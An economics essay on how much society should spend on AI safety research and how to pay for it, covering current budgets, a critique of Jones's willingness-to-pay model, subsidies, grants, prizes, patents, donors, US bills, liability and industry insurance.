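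Anthropic's number has probably risen since the estimate of 119. At the end of November 2026, the company said it was moving more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, after moving dozens earlier, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. This could roughly double the number. But some of the work will protect Anthropic's models and trade secrets from theft, and the company will keep more of the benefit from that work than it would from a published alignment method.

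### Public institutes and donors

Mint calls Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the government, the best-funded agency of its kind in the world, with £240 million granted in 2025, presumably to cover several years. At roughly $1.30 to the pound, its yearly budget is more than eight times that of its American counterpart. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the ratio at almost six in July 2026, so the two comparisons must count something differently. It also reported that the British institute had more than three times as many staff as the American one.

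The American centre received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A bill in Congress would give it $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, believes the centre will need about $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount because nobody could yet say exactly what the centre would need.

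The centre began as the AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. By October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). A month later it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Unpublished tests may still help the government make decisions, but outside researchers can't learn from them. More money for the centre would therefore produce fewer spillovers than it would have before.

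The philanthropic figure is one ChinaTalk writer's estimate, and its upper end is more than twice its lower end. The writer expects giving to go well beyond $1 billion within a year, once OpenAI and Anthropic have sold shares to the public. Current giving and the British and American budgets together come to roughly $350–700 million a year, excluding spending by developers, universities and all other governments.

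Independent safety work in China is short of money for several reasons. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, mostly from companies, compared with $557 billion in the United States. Chinese donors favour established causes such as health and education. Since 2016, foreign non-profits have also had to register with the authorities or work through an approved Chinese partner. That leaves the state to pay for most safety work, but its largest institutes also do many other things, which for some include building more capable models. China's counterpart to the British and American institutes, launched in February 2025, is a network of people employed elsewhere and has no budget of its own.

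### Why the ratios mislead

Safety accounts for about 3% of staff, 6% of one company's research computing, and 12% of the computing used for research by that company's AI systems. It also accounts for about 12% of the generative AI papers that Strauss and colleagues collected from selected companies and universities. These measures are not interchangeable. All of them would probably be higher if reinforcement learning from human feedback were counted as safety work, and lower if it were counted as capability work.

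The total also depends on how borderline spending is classified. Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to study how AI affects economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Someone worried about mass unemployment might count that as safety spending, but someone worried about bioweapons would not. Staff counts also leave out AI agents, a growing part of the workforce. In August 2026, about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time, as Soni reports.

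Safety's share of research spending can also rise without any extra safety work. Suppose a developer spends $60 million on safety and $940 million on capability research. If it halves its capability spending, safety's share rises from 6% to over 11%, although its safety researchers have no more money than before. The slowdown may reduce the danger, but anyone looking only at the ratio could wrongly conclude that safety research had grown.

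### What a lower risk of death is worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) asked what a lower risk of human extinction would be worth to people alive today. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has since taken leave to work at Anthropic, according to the newsletter Platypus Economics. Anthropic has an interest in how governments pay for safety, but the paper predates the move, and anyone can check its arithmetic.

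American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. The figure reflects what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their own chance of dying by one in 100,000, they would pay $10 million in total to save one life on average. Platypus Economics gives the example of airbags, which cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save roughly 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, well below the $10 million agencies use.

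By the same reasoning, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth 1% of $10 million, or $100,000. That is more than annual US gross domestic product (GDP) per person, which is about $85,000. The amount is less surprising given that the typical American has about 40 years of life at stake. Spread over 20 years, the payment would be 5–6% of GDP a year.

Jones compares this with Covid-19. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP by limiting their economic activity, in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He suggests that similar spending might be worthwhile if AI is at least as dangerous, though he accepts that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount. An earlier paper of his, which assumed a slightly higher death rate, found that people would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether. The comparison is good evidence that people will make large sacrifices to avoid a danger they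 can see, but it is weak evidence of how much the same spending would reduce the danger from AI.

### From willingness to pay to a yearly budget

The right budget also depends on what the spending achieves. In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% chance that AI kills everyone in ten years' time. No amount of money can remove half of that risk, and each year's worth of GDP spent on prevention halves what is left of the other half:

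remaining risk = 0.5% + 0.5% × 0.5^(years' worth of GDP spent)

A 40-year-old will have about 30 years left when the danger arrives, so Jones lowers the value of a life to $7.5 million. After discounting for the wait, this is about 120 times what a person consumes in a year. Removing all of the removable risk is therefore worth 0.5% × 120, or 0.6 of a year's GDP. Jones then gives an approximate rule, under which spending is worthwhile only if:

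effectiveness × length of the risk period × willingness to pay > 1

In the main case:

0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3

Effectiveness is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate. Willingness to pay is also measured in years of GDP. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6 and the best budget would be zero.

The table shows what Jones's full formula gives when one assumption changes at a time.

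| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP each year | Remaining risk, % |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main case | 15.8 | 0.67 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3 | 0.39 |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2 | 1.20 |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 | 0.93 |
| A year's GDP eliminates a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 | 0.93 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 | 0.78 |
| The danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2 | 0.62 |
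| One future generation also counts | 29.5 | 0.56 |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0 to 2%. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was zero in 33.1% of the simulations, usually because the risk was small or hard to reduce, and at least 1% of GDP in 65.1%. It fell between zero and 1% in fewer than 2% of them, so a small budget was rarely best. When Jones let the initial risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%, and the best budget was at least 1% of GDP in 86.5% of the simulations.

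### Ten years of spending, one year of cost

Jones's main result seems inconsistent with the willingness to pay it is based on. Spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years would cost almost 1.6 years' GDP. That spending would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about 0.4 of a year's GDP on Jones's figures. Even removing all of the removable risk would be worth 0.6 of a year's GDP.

The likely explanation is that Jones counted ten years of spending when he calculated how far the risk falls, but only one year of lost consumption when he calculated the cost. If the cost also covers ten years, the length of the period drops out of the rule:

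effectiveness × willingness to pay > 1

In the main case, this gives 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so the best budget is zero. (The paper carries the label "Version 0.5", but Jones used the original rule again in slides for a talk in July 2025.)

The correction matters less to anyone who thinks the risk is high. With the full formula and the other assumptions unchanged, spending becomes worthwhile once the initial risk exceeds roughly 2.4%. An initial risk of 5% would justify spending 8.3% of GDP a year, and a risk of 10% would justify 15.8%, the same budgets Jones reports for risks a tenth as large. AI researchers' median estimates of the risk fall between 5% and 10%. Counting one future generation would justify spending about 5% of GDP even at an initial risk of 1%.

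But the finding that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios would no longer hold. By a rough recalculation, spending nothing would be best in about five out of six of the main simulations, and in about half of those that allow risks of up to 10%.

### What the first billion dollars might do

Even if the best budget in the corrected model is zero, another $1 billion of safety research could still be worth funding. American GDP is about $30 trillion a year, so in Jones's main case the first $1 billion removes about 1/43,000 of the removable risk. On average, this saves about 40 American lives, worth $400 million. However, that estimate comes from a guess about what spending an entire year's GDP on safety would achieve, and the best projects may do far more per dollar than the average one.

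Suppose the first $1 billion spent on AI safety removed 1% of the removable risk. It would save 17,000 American lives on average, worth $170 billion at $10 million each. To break even, it would need to save only 100 lives, which means removing about 1/17,000 of the removable risk.

Nobody has good evidence on where real research falls in this range. Jones ends his slides by asking how much society spends now and what evidence there is that the spending works. His own rough estimates show how uncertain the inputs are. In the paper, he assumed that 1% more spending would reduce the risk by 0.01% of its level, and multiplied this by a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years' consumption to get 1.8% of GDP. In the slides, he assumed that spending was ten times as effective and the risk a tenth as large, which gives the same result.

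### Spending on more than research

Jones's budget covers anything that lowers the risk, and much of it might not go to research. Society could also lower the risk by developing AI more slowly, guarding models against theft, or stockpiling vaccines in case someone uses AI to design a virus. The Covid-19 losses came from reduced economic activity, so they are a poor guide to how much to spend on research.

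What society gives up for more safety research also depends on what that research replaces. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, compares taking the computing from customers with taking it from capability research. Taking it from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new level of AI arrives, but customers wait longer for better models. If those models would be very valuable to customers, less is lost by giving customers less computing in the meantime. Otherwise, some of the computing should come from capability research as well.

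In Gan's main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety, with most of the shift early on, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. With a starting chance of 25%, it falls to 14%. These figures depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. But Gan finds little disadvantage in committing a fixed share of computing power to safety before anyone knows how well the methods will work, unless the safety work also makes AI more capable. That is a reason to spend something on safety now rather than wait for better evidence.

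### How fast the field could grow

One per cent of American GDP is about $300 billion a year, hundreds of times the $350–700 million from donors and the two public institutes. That would pay for 300,000 researchers if each cost $1 million a year, including computing. Glass.ai found 373 safety staff at four of the leading developers, so even if spending that much were justified, the field could not use it well next year.

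Hiring is already difficult on a much smaller scale. FedScoop reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress that the government struggles to recruit people who can test AI models because they could easily earn more in the private sector. If funders all raised their budgets at once, much of the money could go to higher pay for the same people. Developers can expand safety work faster by reassigning staff, as Anthropic did with engineers who had been training and running its models. Computing power is also easier to buy than experienced staff are to hire, though people still have to decide how to use it.

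### A large budget doesn't prove an externality

Even if Jones's original figures were right and society should spend 15.8% of GDP on prevention, this would not show that safety research has positive externalities. His model contains one representative person, who pays for all the prevention and receives all the benefit. It has no developer that might spend too little because outsiders receive some of the benefit. Similarly, a homeowner can be right to spend a tenth of a year's income on repairing a leaking roof even if the neighbours gain nothing.

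A large optimal budget also wouldn't explain why actual spending is low. Developers might be ignoring other people's losses, but they might also think the danger is small or be unable to find good researchers. Jones mentions externalities only at the end of the paper, where he calls those of AI companies huge and asks whether governments should tax AI chips to fund safety research.

The externality depends on who gains from the next project. The hypothetical $1 billion programme that removes 1% of the removable risk lowers the chance of disaster by 0.005 percentage points. That reduction is worth $170 billion to Americans but at most $50 million to a developer with $1 trillion to lose, so the developer won't pay for the programme.

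## Paying for research that the market underfunds

A developer that would gain $50 million from a safety programme that costs $1 billion would carry it out if someone else paid slightly more than 95% of the bill. Governments and donors can cover that share through subsidies, grants, prizes and other arrangements, which differ mainly in who picks the research and who loses money if it fails.

### How large a subsidy would have to be

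In the first worked example, *x* million dollars of safety research is worth 100·ln(1+*x*) million dollars to society, and the developer captures a tenth of that. If the government pays a share *s* of every dollar, the developer keeps spending until its gain from the next dollar falls to the part it still pays itself:

10/(1+*x*) = 1 − *s*, so *x* = 10/(1 − *s*) − 1

| Subsidy | Spending, $ million | Government pays, $ million | Total benefit minus spending, $ million |
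| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9 | 0 | 221.3 |
| 50% | 19 | 9.5 | 280.6 |
| 75% | 39 | 29.3 | 329.9 |
| 90% | 99 | 89.1 | 361.5 |
| 95% | 199 | 189.1 | 330.8 |

The best subsidy rate equals the share of the next dollar's benefit that goes to other people, which is 90% here. Subsidizing half the cost adds only $10 million of research. The best rate would also be 90% for five developers that use one another's results, because each still captures a tenth of the benefit. The table's figures exclude the economic cost of taxation. If raising a dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 25 cents, the best subsidy falls to about 87.5% and spending falls to $79 million.

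About $8 million of the government's $89 million replaces money that the developer would have spent anyway. Subsidizing only the spending above $9 million would avoid this, but the government would have to know what the developer would have spent without help. The original American research tax credit, introduced in 1981, used each company's average research spending over the previous three years as a baseline. A company that spent more on research one year therefore raised its own baseline and got smaller credits later.

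The government also has to know how much the developer captures. Suppose it pays 90% because it believes the developer captures a tenth.

| Developer really captures | Spending without subsidy | Spending with 90% subsidy | Net benefit without subsidy | Net benefit with 90% subsidy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 1 | 19 | 68.3 | 280.6 |
| 10% | 9 | 99 | 221.3 | 361.5 |
| 30% | 29 | 299 | 311.1 | 271.4 |

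If the developer really captures 30% of the benefit, the subsidy leaves society worse off than no subsidy would, because it pays for $200 million of research that isn't worth its cost.

A single company's projects can differ just as much in the subsidy they need. Of the three $20 million projects compared earlier, the developer would do the accuracy training anyway, so a 90% subsidy would give it $18 million without changing what it does. Removing weapons knowledge needs a subsidy of just over 75%. Making an agent wait for human approval costs the developer $5 million in lost profit beyond the cost of the research, so it would refuse even if the government paid for all the research.

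### Tax credits in practice

Ordinary research tax credits lead companies to do more research. In 2008 Britain raised the asset limit for its more generous research tax relief from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (2023), by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it. The newly eligible companies patented considerably more, for up to seven years, and so did other companies with similar technology. This is strong evidence that the money paid for real research and that other companies gained some of the benefit. But the effect was probably large because smaller companies are often short of cash, so a developer that can raise billions from investors may respond much less.

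Companies can also collect the money by relabelling other expenses as research. China gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (2021), Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of reported research spending.

Safety research would be even easier to fake, since experts disagree about whether training on human feedback counts as safety work. With a 90% subsidy for safety research, Anthropic could collect $90 million without changing any experiments, by reclassifying $100 million of what it now counts as capability research but which also serves safety. A credit for all research would remove the incentive to reclassify, but it would make capability research cheaper by the same proportion as safety research.

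Part of any subsidy also goes to researchers as higher pay. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?* (1998), Austan Goolsbee found that federal research spending pushed up scientists' pay, and that estimates that ignore this could overstate the spending's effect on the amount of research by 30–50%. The problem is probably worse in a field with only a few hundred specialists at the leading companies.

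### Grants for alignment research

With a grant, the funder chooses the project, which makes relabelling harder. Grants suit work whose benefits are distant or have no obvious owner. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, gives the example of detecting harmful collective behaviour among AI agents. The earlier survey of three developers found no papers on this problem.

Britain's AI Security Institute launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project in July 2025 with just over £15 million. By February 2026, other governments, companies and donors had joined, and the fund had reached £27 million. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute judged each application on its relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and team,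 and shortlisted 101. It then helped those applicants improve their plans and budgets before expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals. Sixty projects, about one in 13 applications, won funding.

The average is about £450,000 per project, and the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported at the launch that the fund would also offer up to £5 million in cloud computing credits.

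The projects vary. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could help control AI systems. A Stanford team is testing a training method whose outcome should be easier to predict. The team will also examine whether a change to the transformer speeds up training and improves performance, which is research a developer might well have funded itself.

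The first awards date from February 2026, so it is too early to judge the results. The UK government promised a second round at the time in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, and the AI Security Institute expected to open it that summer. The institute later closed applications and said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though it expects to run other academic grants. That uncertainty reduces the value of the money already spent, because researchers are less likely to move into a field if there may be no further grants. A separate British programme, described in the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, made 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 for protecting infrastructure and other social systems from AI risks.

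Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) contributes to the Alignment Project but also puts £59 million into a single approach. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which began in 2024, aims to combine mathematical models of the world with proofs that an AI system's actions will stay within agreed limits. Few companies would pay for this before knowing whether it works. ARIA's early grants funded mathematical groundwork, and success there would be weak evidence that such proofs could ever cover a hospital or a power grid.

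American science agencies mostly fund AI research in general. *Preparing for Launch*, by Fist, Burga and Hwang, cites $100 million for the National Science Foundation (NSF)'s AI institutes in 2025 and $68 million from the Department of Energy for AI in science in 2024. The NSF's programme on safe machine learning was much smaller. Its first awards, in 2023, totalled $10.9 million, and Open Philanthropy, a large private foundation, helped fund them.

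### Whether public money displaces private money

Government spending can displace private spending, just as spending by a generous developer does. If taxpayers fund and publish $7 million of the research that the five developers share, the developers spend $7 million less and the total stays at $9 million. To reach the social optimum, taxpayers would have to pay the full $99 million, compared with $89.1 million under the 90% subsidy. A grant avoids this problem if it pays for work that developers would never do. It can also increase private spending if it produces ideas that companies want to develop.

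Economists have found that public research funding can either displace private spending or increase it. Paul David, Bronwyn Hall and Andrew Toole reviewed 35 years of evidence in *Is Public R&D a Complement or Substitute for Private R&D?* (2000) and found displacement in about a third of the studies. In the same year, Scott Wallsten reported that American research grants to small businesses replaced the companies' own money dollar for dollar. But in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Enrico Moretti, Claudia Steinwender and John Van Reenen found that a 10% rise in government-funded research, driven by defence spending, led companies to raise their own research spending by 5–6%.

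Sabrina Howell's *Financing Innovation* (2017) suggests that a grant's design matters. She compared energy start-ups that narrowly won a government grant with those that narrowly missed one. A small early grant roughly doubled a start-up's chance of later getting venture capital, while a larger follow-up grant did little. Early money may help most because it pays for a prototype that shows investors whether an idea works.

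None of this evidence concerns AI safety, but the Alignment Project could supply some. About 41 shortlisted applicants didn't receive a grant. The share of them who did their proposed research anyway would suggest how much of the funded work would have happened without the grants. The institute would need to follow both funded and unfunded applicants, and the comparison would be fairest between those with similar scores.

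### Government laboratories and shared computing

A government laboratory can do work that universities and rival developers could not easily do, such as testing whether a model helps someone make nerve agents, which may require classified knowledge. It also has less reason than a developer to hide bad results. The AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. But that access is voluntary and developers can withdraw it, while ministers can cut the institute's budget or change its purpose. A public laboratory can also quickly stop producing public knowledge, as the American centre did when it decided to stop publishing its research.

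The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, recommended in August 2026 that the American centre receive at least $84 million a year, enough for 184 staff by the institute's earlier estimate. The institute considers the centre's independence more important than its size. It wants the centre to place staff at AI developers and contract directly with those companies for work such as monitoring models or giving alignment teams more computing power.

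Such contracts would specify the work more precisely than a tax credit does, but developers could still shift their own resources away from safety work. If an alignment team has 1,000 chips and the government pays for another 1,000, the developer can quietly move the original 1,000 to capability research. The contract would therefore have to set the team's total computing power, not just the government's contribution.

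Shared public computing helps outsiders who can't afford to test their ideas. Britain opened Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, in 2025. The United States has a pilot programme for academics, and the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a plan to make it permanent and open it to government bodies and small companies. If the managers who allocate time on these machines favour projects with quick, measurable results, most of it may go to capability research.

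### Prizes and purchase commitments

If nobody wins a prize, the funder pays only for running the competition. The Institute for Progress argues that prizes work when the goal is clear but there is no obvious team or approach to fund. They work less well when nobody can tell whether an entry has succeeded. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, held a contest for ways to make an AI model's answers reflect the information it holds internally. It paid $274,000 for promising partial ideas because nobody had solved the problem. This may have been a good way to find talented people, but it was closer to giving small grants for work already done. The draft Great American AI Act would create federal prizes in several fields, including interpretability, where the organizers would first have to agree on what counts as an explanation.

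Verification may be a better subject. It covers tools that would let developers or countries prove they are keeping an agreement on how they use their chips, without revealing trade secrets. One developer gains little from inventing such a tool if its rivals don't use it. The Institute for Progress reports that, even on some optimistic counts, barely 50 people worldwide work on the technology, and considers it too far from commercial use for companies to develop alone. It proposes simple prizes for well-defined problems, such as working out from a data centre's power use what kind of job it is running.

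It also proposes a larger contest in which teams make mock agreements, receive real hardware, and win money for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that another team broke them. This would test the tools against people trying to defeat them, as a real agreement would. The organizers would have to provide a suitable cluster, which could cost tens of millions of dollars. Otherwise, only wealthy companies could enter, and even they would risk their own money on a contest they might lose.

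An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product if somebody makes it. Five governments and the Gates Foundation made such a promise, worth $1.5 billion, for vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. In *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that three vaccines had qualified and reached more than 150 million children. But companies had nearly finished developing the first vaccines when the programme began, so the programme is better evidence that commitments get factories built than that they get new research done.

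A purchase commitment could support AI safety by paying developers to adopt safety methods. The rival in an earlier example refused to spend $4 million on installing a free safety method that would save it only $1 million. A promise of a little over $3 million for each verified installation would make installing it worthwhile. But the contract would have to define success by some test, which would give developers a reason to train their models to pass it. Drugs are easier to check, and the Institute for Progress recommends purchase commitments for antivirals that work against many viruses. These would protect people whether or not an attacker had used AI.

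### Why patents suit safety poorly

A patent holder profits by charging for a method or keeping others from using it, but a safety method does most of its good when as many developers as possible use it.

Suppose a patented method is worth $6 million to each of five rivals and $2 million to each of five others, after installation costs. Each rival that uses it also spares the public $20 million of harm.

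| One price for all, $ million | Rivals that buy | Patent holder earns, $ million | Benefit to the public, $ million |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 5 | 30 | 100 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 200 |
| Free | 10 | 0 | 200 |

The patent holder earns the most by charging $6 million, but at that price half the industry goes without the method and the public loses $100 million worth of protection. If criminals switch to the unprotected models, most of even the first $100 million in protection may not be real. The government could buy the patent and let everyone use the method, but it would face the old problem of working out what the method is worth.

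Patents have practical drawbacks too. Developers train their models in private, so a patent holder may never discover that a rival copied the method. A patent application must also explain the invention, which could help people defeat a misuse filter.

It is less clear that patents would slow later safety research. Heidi Williams found in 2013 that the genetics company Celera's claims on human gene sequences had reduced later research and product development by about 20–30%. However, Celera's claims relied on a form of contract rather than patents, and in 2019 Williams and Bhaven Sampat found that gene patents had little effect on average. The price of using a patented method is therefore a stronger objection to patents than their effect on later inventors.

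A developer can also use a patent to keep a method available. Volvo patented the modern three-point seat belt around 1960 and let other carmakers use it for free. This worked because Volvo chose to give up the income, which the patent gave it no reason to do.

### Donors, including those who got rich from AI

Donors can pay to protect strangers simply because they care about them. They don't need a tax law or a majority in Congress, and they can fund an unpopular idea quickly. But donors can also free ride on one another, giving less because they expect others to give.

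Philanthropic funding can disappear. In 2022 the Future Fund, which drew its money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed about $130 million in four months to AI safety and other causes. FTX went bankrupt that November, the fund's staff resigned, and many grantees never received money they had planned around.

Employees of AI companies may soon become the next large group of donors. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects share sales to make many safety-minded employees very rich, and worries that too few organizations are ready to use their money well. He is writing about political campaigning, and warns that concentrated spending there could provoke a backlash. Research organizations would also have trouble using the money well, because experienced people are already hard to hire.

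Former employees may be unusually good at choosing research to fund because they know which problems developers neglect. They also have a conflict of interest if they keep their shares. A donor with $20 million in a developer's shares would lose $2 million if they funded a study showing that the developer's safeguards don't work and the share price fell by 10%. Few donors would suppress a study for that reason, but researchers who hope for another grant may not propose it.

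Developers also fund some of this research. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the Alignment Project's £27 million, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business also contribute. Sending the money through a public institute gives an outside body a say in how it is spent, although that body depends on developers for access to their models. The gift adds less than it seems to if OpenAI would have spent the same amount on similar research itself.

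Donations may also displace public funding. In *Does the Government Free Ride?* (1994), Elizabeth Becker and Cotton Lindsay found that American states gave public colleges less when private donors gave more. Legislators could treat AI safety the same way, particularly if newspapers report that billionaires are paying for it. Conversely, James Andreoni and Abigail Payne estimated in 2011 that a government grant to a charity reduces private donations by about 75% of the grant's value, mostly because the charity puts less effort into fundraising. Funders could limit both problems by matching each other's contributions, so that one pays less if the other withdraws.

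### What Congress had done by December 2026

The Great American AI Act is the broadest American proposal to pay for this research. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released it as a draft in June 2026. Besides the prizes and shared computing, it would authorize $100 million a year for the federal testing centre from 2027 to 2029 and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal government scale. It would also allow grants to maintainers of critical open-source software. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate law, because an authorization only permits the spending.

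Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte and Trahan had split the draft into 11 bills. The House Science Committee had passed those assigned to it, including one to put the testing centre into law, but none had reached the full House by mid-September. Obernolte hoped to combine the bills for a vote in December. UIDP, a network of universities and companies, had predicted that a few of the provisions would end up in the annual defence bill. But the Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described that bill's future as uncertain after the November elections, which gave the Democrats control of both chambers from January. Any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it.

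Money for the testing centre may have the best prospects in the new Congress. Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, calls it the most obvious thing to add to a bill that the president would find hard to veto. Other proposals rely on rules, not research money. On 19 November, the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs announced a bill with required safety plans, incident reports and civil penalties, but no mention of research funding (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is rewriting the separate bill that contains the original draft's safety rules, and may go ahead without Obernolte.

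## Liability, insurance, minimum standards and joint research

Governments can also close part of the gap without funding research themselves. They can make developers pay for more of the harm they cause, require a minimum level of safety, or let rivals share the cost of research that none would do alone.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability lets the victims of an AI system claim damages from the company responsible. In an earlier example, a safety method was free to use but would cost a rival $4 million to install. The rival refused because the method would save it only $1 million, though it would also spare the public $15 million of harm. If the victims could collect that $15 million from the rival, the method would be worth $16 million to it, and it would install the method. The government wouldn't have to choose the method or know what it was worth.

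Liability does less for the developer that invents a safety method. If it publishes the method, it pays less for its own accidents but earns nothing when the method prevents accidents at other companies. It could sell the method instead, since the rival in the example would now pay up to $12 million for it. Liability therefore creates customers for safety methods, but selling a method keeps it from anyone who won't pay.

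A developer's incentive to do safety work also depends on the liability rule. Under a negligence rule, a developer pays only if it was careless. Ideally, a court would call it careless for skipping any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents, but Trout explains that courts mostly compare a company's conduct with best practice in its industry. Suppose a new test costs $2 million and would prevent $5 million of harm. If no other developer runs the test, a court probably won't blame a developer for skipping it. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm however careful it was, so running the test saves it $3 million.

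Strict liability can also stop a developer from releasing something useful. Suppose a medical model would earn its developer $100 million, give patients another $500 million of benefit that they don't pay for, and cause $200 million of harm. Society would gain $400 million from the release, but the developer would lose $100 million if it had to pay for all the harm.

Liability also stops working once the damage exceeds what the developer can pay. For medium-sized disasters, this limit matters less than it did recently. Using figures from mid-2025, Trout thought a sudden $20 billion bill would probably bankrupt many AI start-ups, with Anthropic a possible exception. Anthropic now has more than six times that amount on hand. Trout also doubted that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would act very differently if they had to hold $20 billion in cash for accidents, and thought the race for customers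 distorted their decisions more. This is an intuition, but it is a reasonable basis for not expecting too much from a larger reserve.

Some disasters would still cost far more than any company could pay. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. On average, the experts gave 18 of these risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as they are. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. American agencies value a life at $10 million, which would put the loss from a million deaths at $10 trillion.

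The averages are opinions, not measured frequencies, and the definition of catastrophe included harms for which a court could hardly set damages, such as the collapse of democracy. The experts also thought that users and the public were most exposed to the risks, while developers and governments were most responsible for dealing with them. Liability is meant to correct that mismatch, but it would be least effective for the worst harms on the list.

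### Insurers that pay for safety research

A law requiring insurance could let victims collect more. It could also make developers less careful, because the insurer would pay for part of any accident. Economists call this moral hazard. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent accidents outweigh this effect. An insurer can inspect its clients, charge the riskier ones more, refuse to cover those without certain safeguards, or pay for research.

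Suppose a $30 million research project would cut expected claims by $12 million at each of five developers.

| Who decides | Saving it counts, $ million | Does the project pay? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One developer | 12 | No |
| An insurer that covers two developers | 24 | No |
| An insurer that covers all five | 60 | Yes |

An insurer that covers the whole industry can share the results with every developer and still collect the full saving. Competing insurers have less reason to pay for the research, because once one of them has made its clients safer, another can win those clients with a lower premium. Trout cites evidence, including a study of housing insurance in Switzerland, that monopoly insurers spend more on preventing losses.

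Trout would prefer a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. The members keep any surplus, understand the business, and can put pressure on a careless peer. The main precedent comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American plant owners realized that one company's accident could ruin the reputation of all of them. They set up an institute that inspects plants and does research. Their mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, now requires its members to belong to the institute and uses the inspections to set premiums.

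An investor-owned insurer covered the nuclear industry's liability to outsiders before Three Mile Island, and Trout takes the accident as a sign that mutuals work better. The accident is weak evidence for this, because federal regulators and a badly frightened industry also had reasons to improve safety afterwards. And the industry's mutual mainly covers its owners' losses, such as damaged plants, so its success doesn't show how well a mutual would protect outsiders.

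Trout doesn't expect AI developers to create such an insurer without a legal push, and thinks a badly designed law would achieve little.

| | Poor design | Trout's proposal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who must buy insurance | Many developers and companies that use AI | A few leading developers |
| What it covers | Mostly small, frequent accidents | Named catastrophes, which insurers can't exclude |
| Minimum cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
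| Who may provide it | Almost anyone, including a developer's own subsidiary | Financially strong insurers, but no subsidiary that insures only its parent |

The ban on subsidiaries matters most for shared research. Without the ban, Google or Microsoft could insure itself through a subsidiary, which would gain nothing from making other developers safer.

Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurance companies cover them jointly if they didn't. Developers would have good reason to prefer the mutual, because the insurance companies' joint scheme would probably charge more and prevent fewer accidents.

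Even an insurer that covers the whole industry benefits only from preventing claims it would have to pay. If its policies pay at most $2 billion, removing a 1% chance of a $20 billion accident is worth $200 million to society but only $20 million to the insurer. Trout also concedes that insurers wouldn't fund speculative new kinds of AI unrelated to their clients' current products. Insurers are more likely to fund tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to control untrustworthy AI agents.

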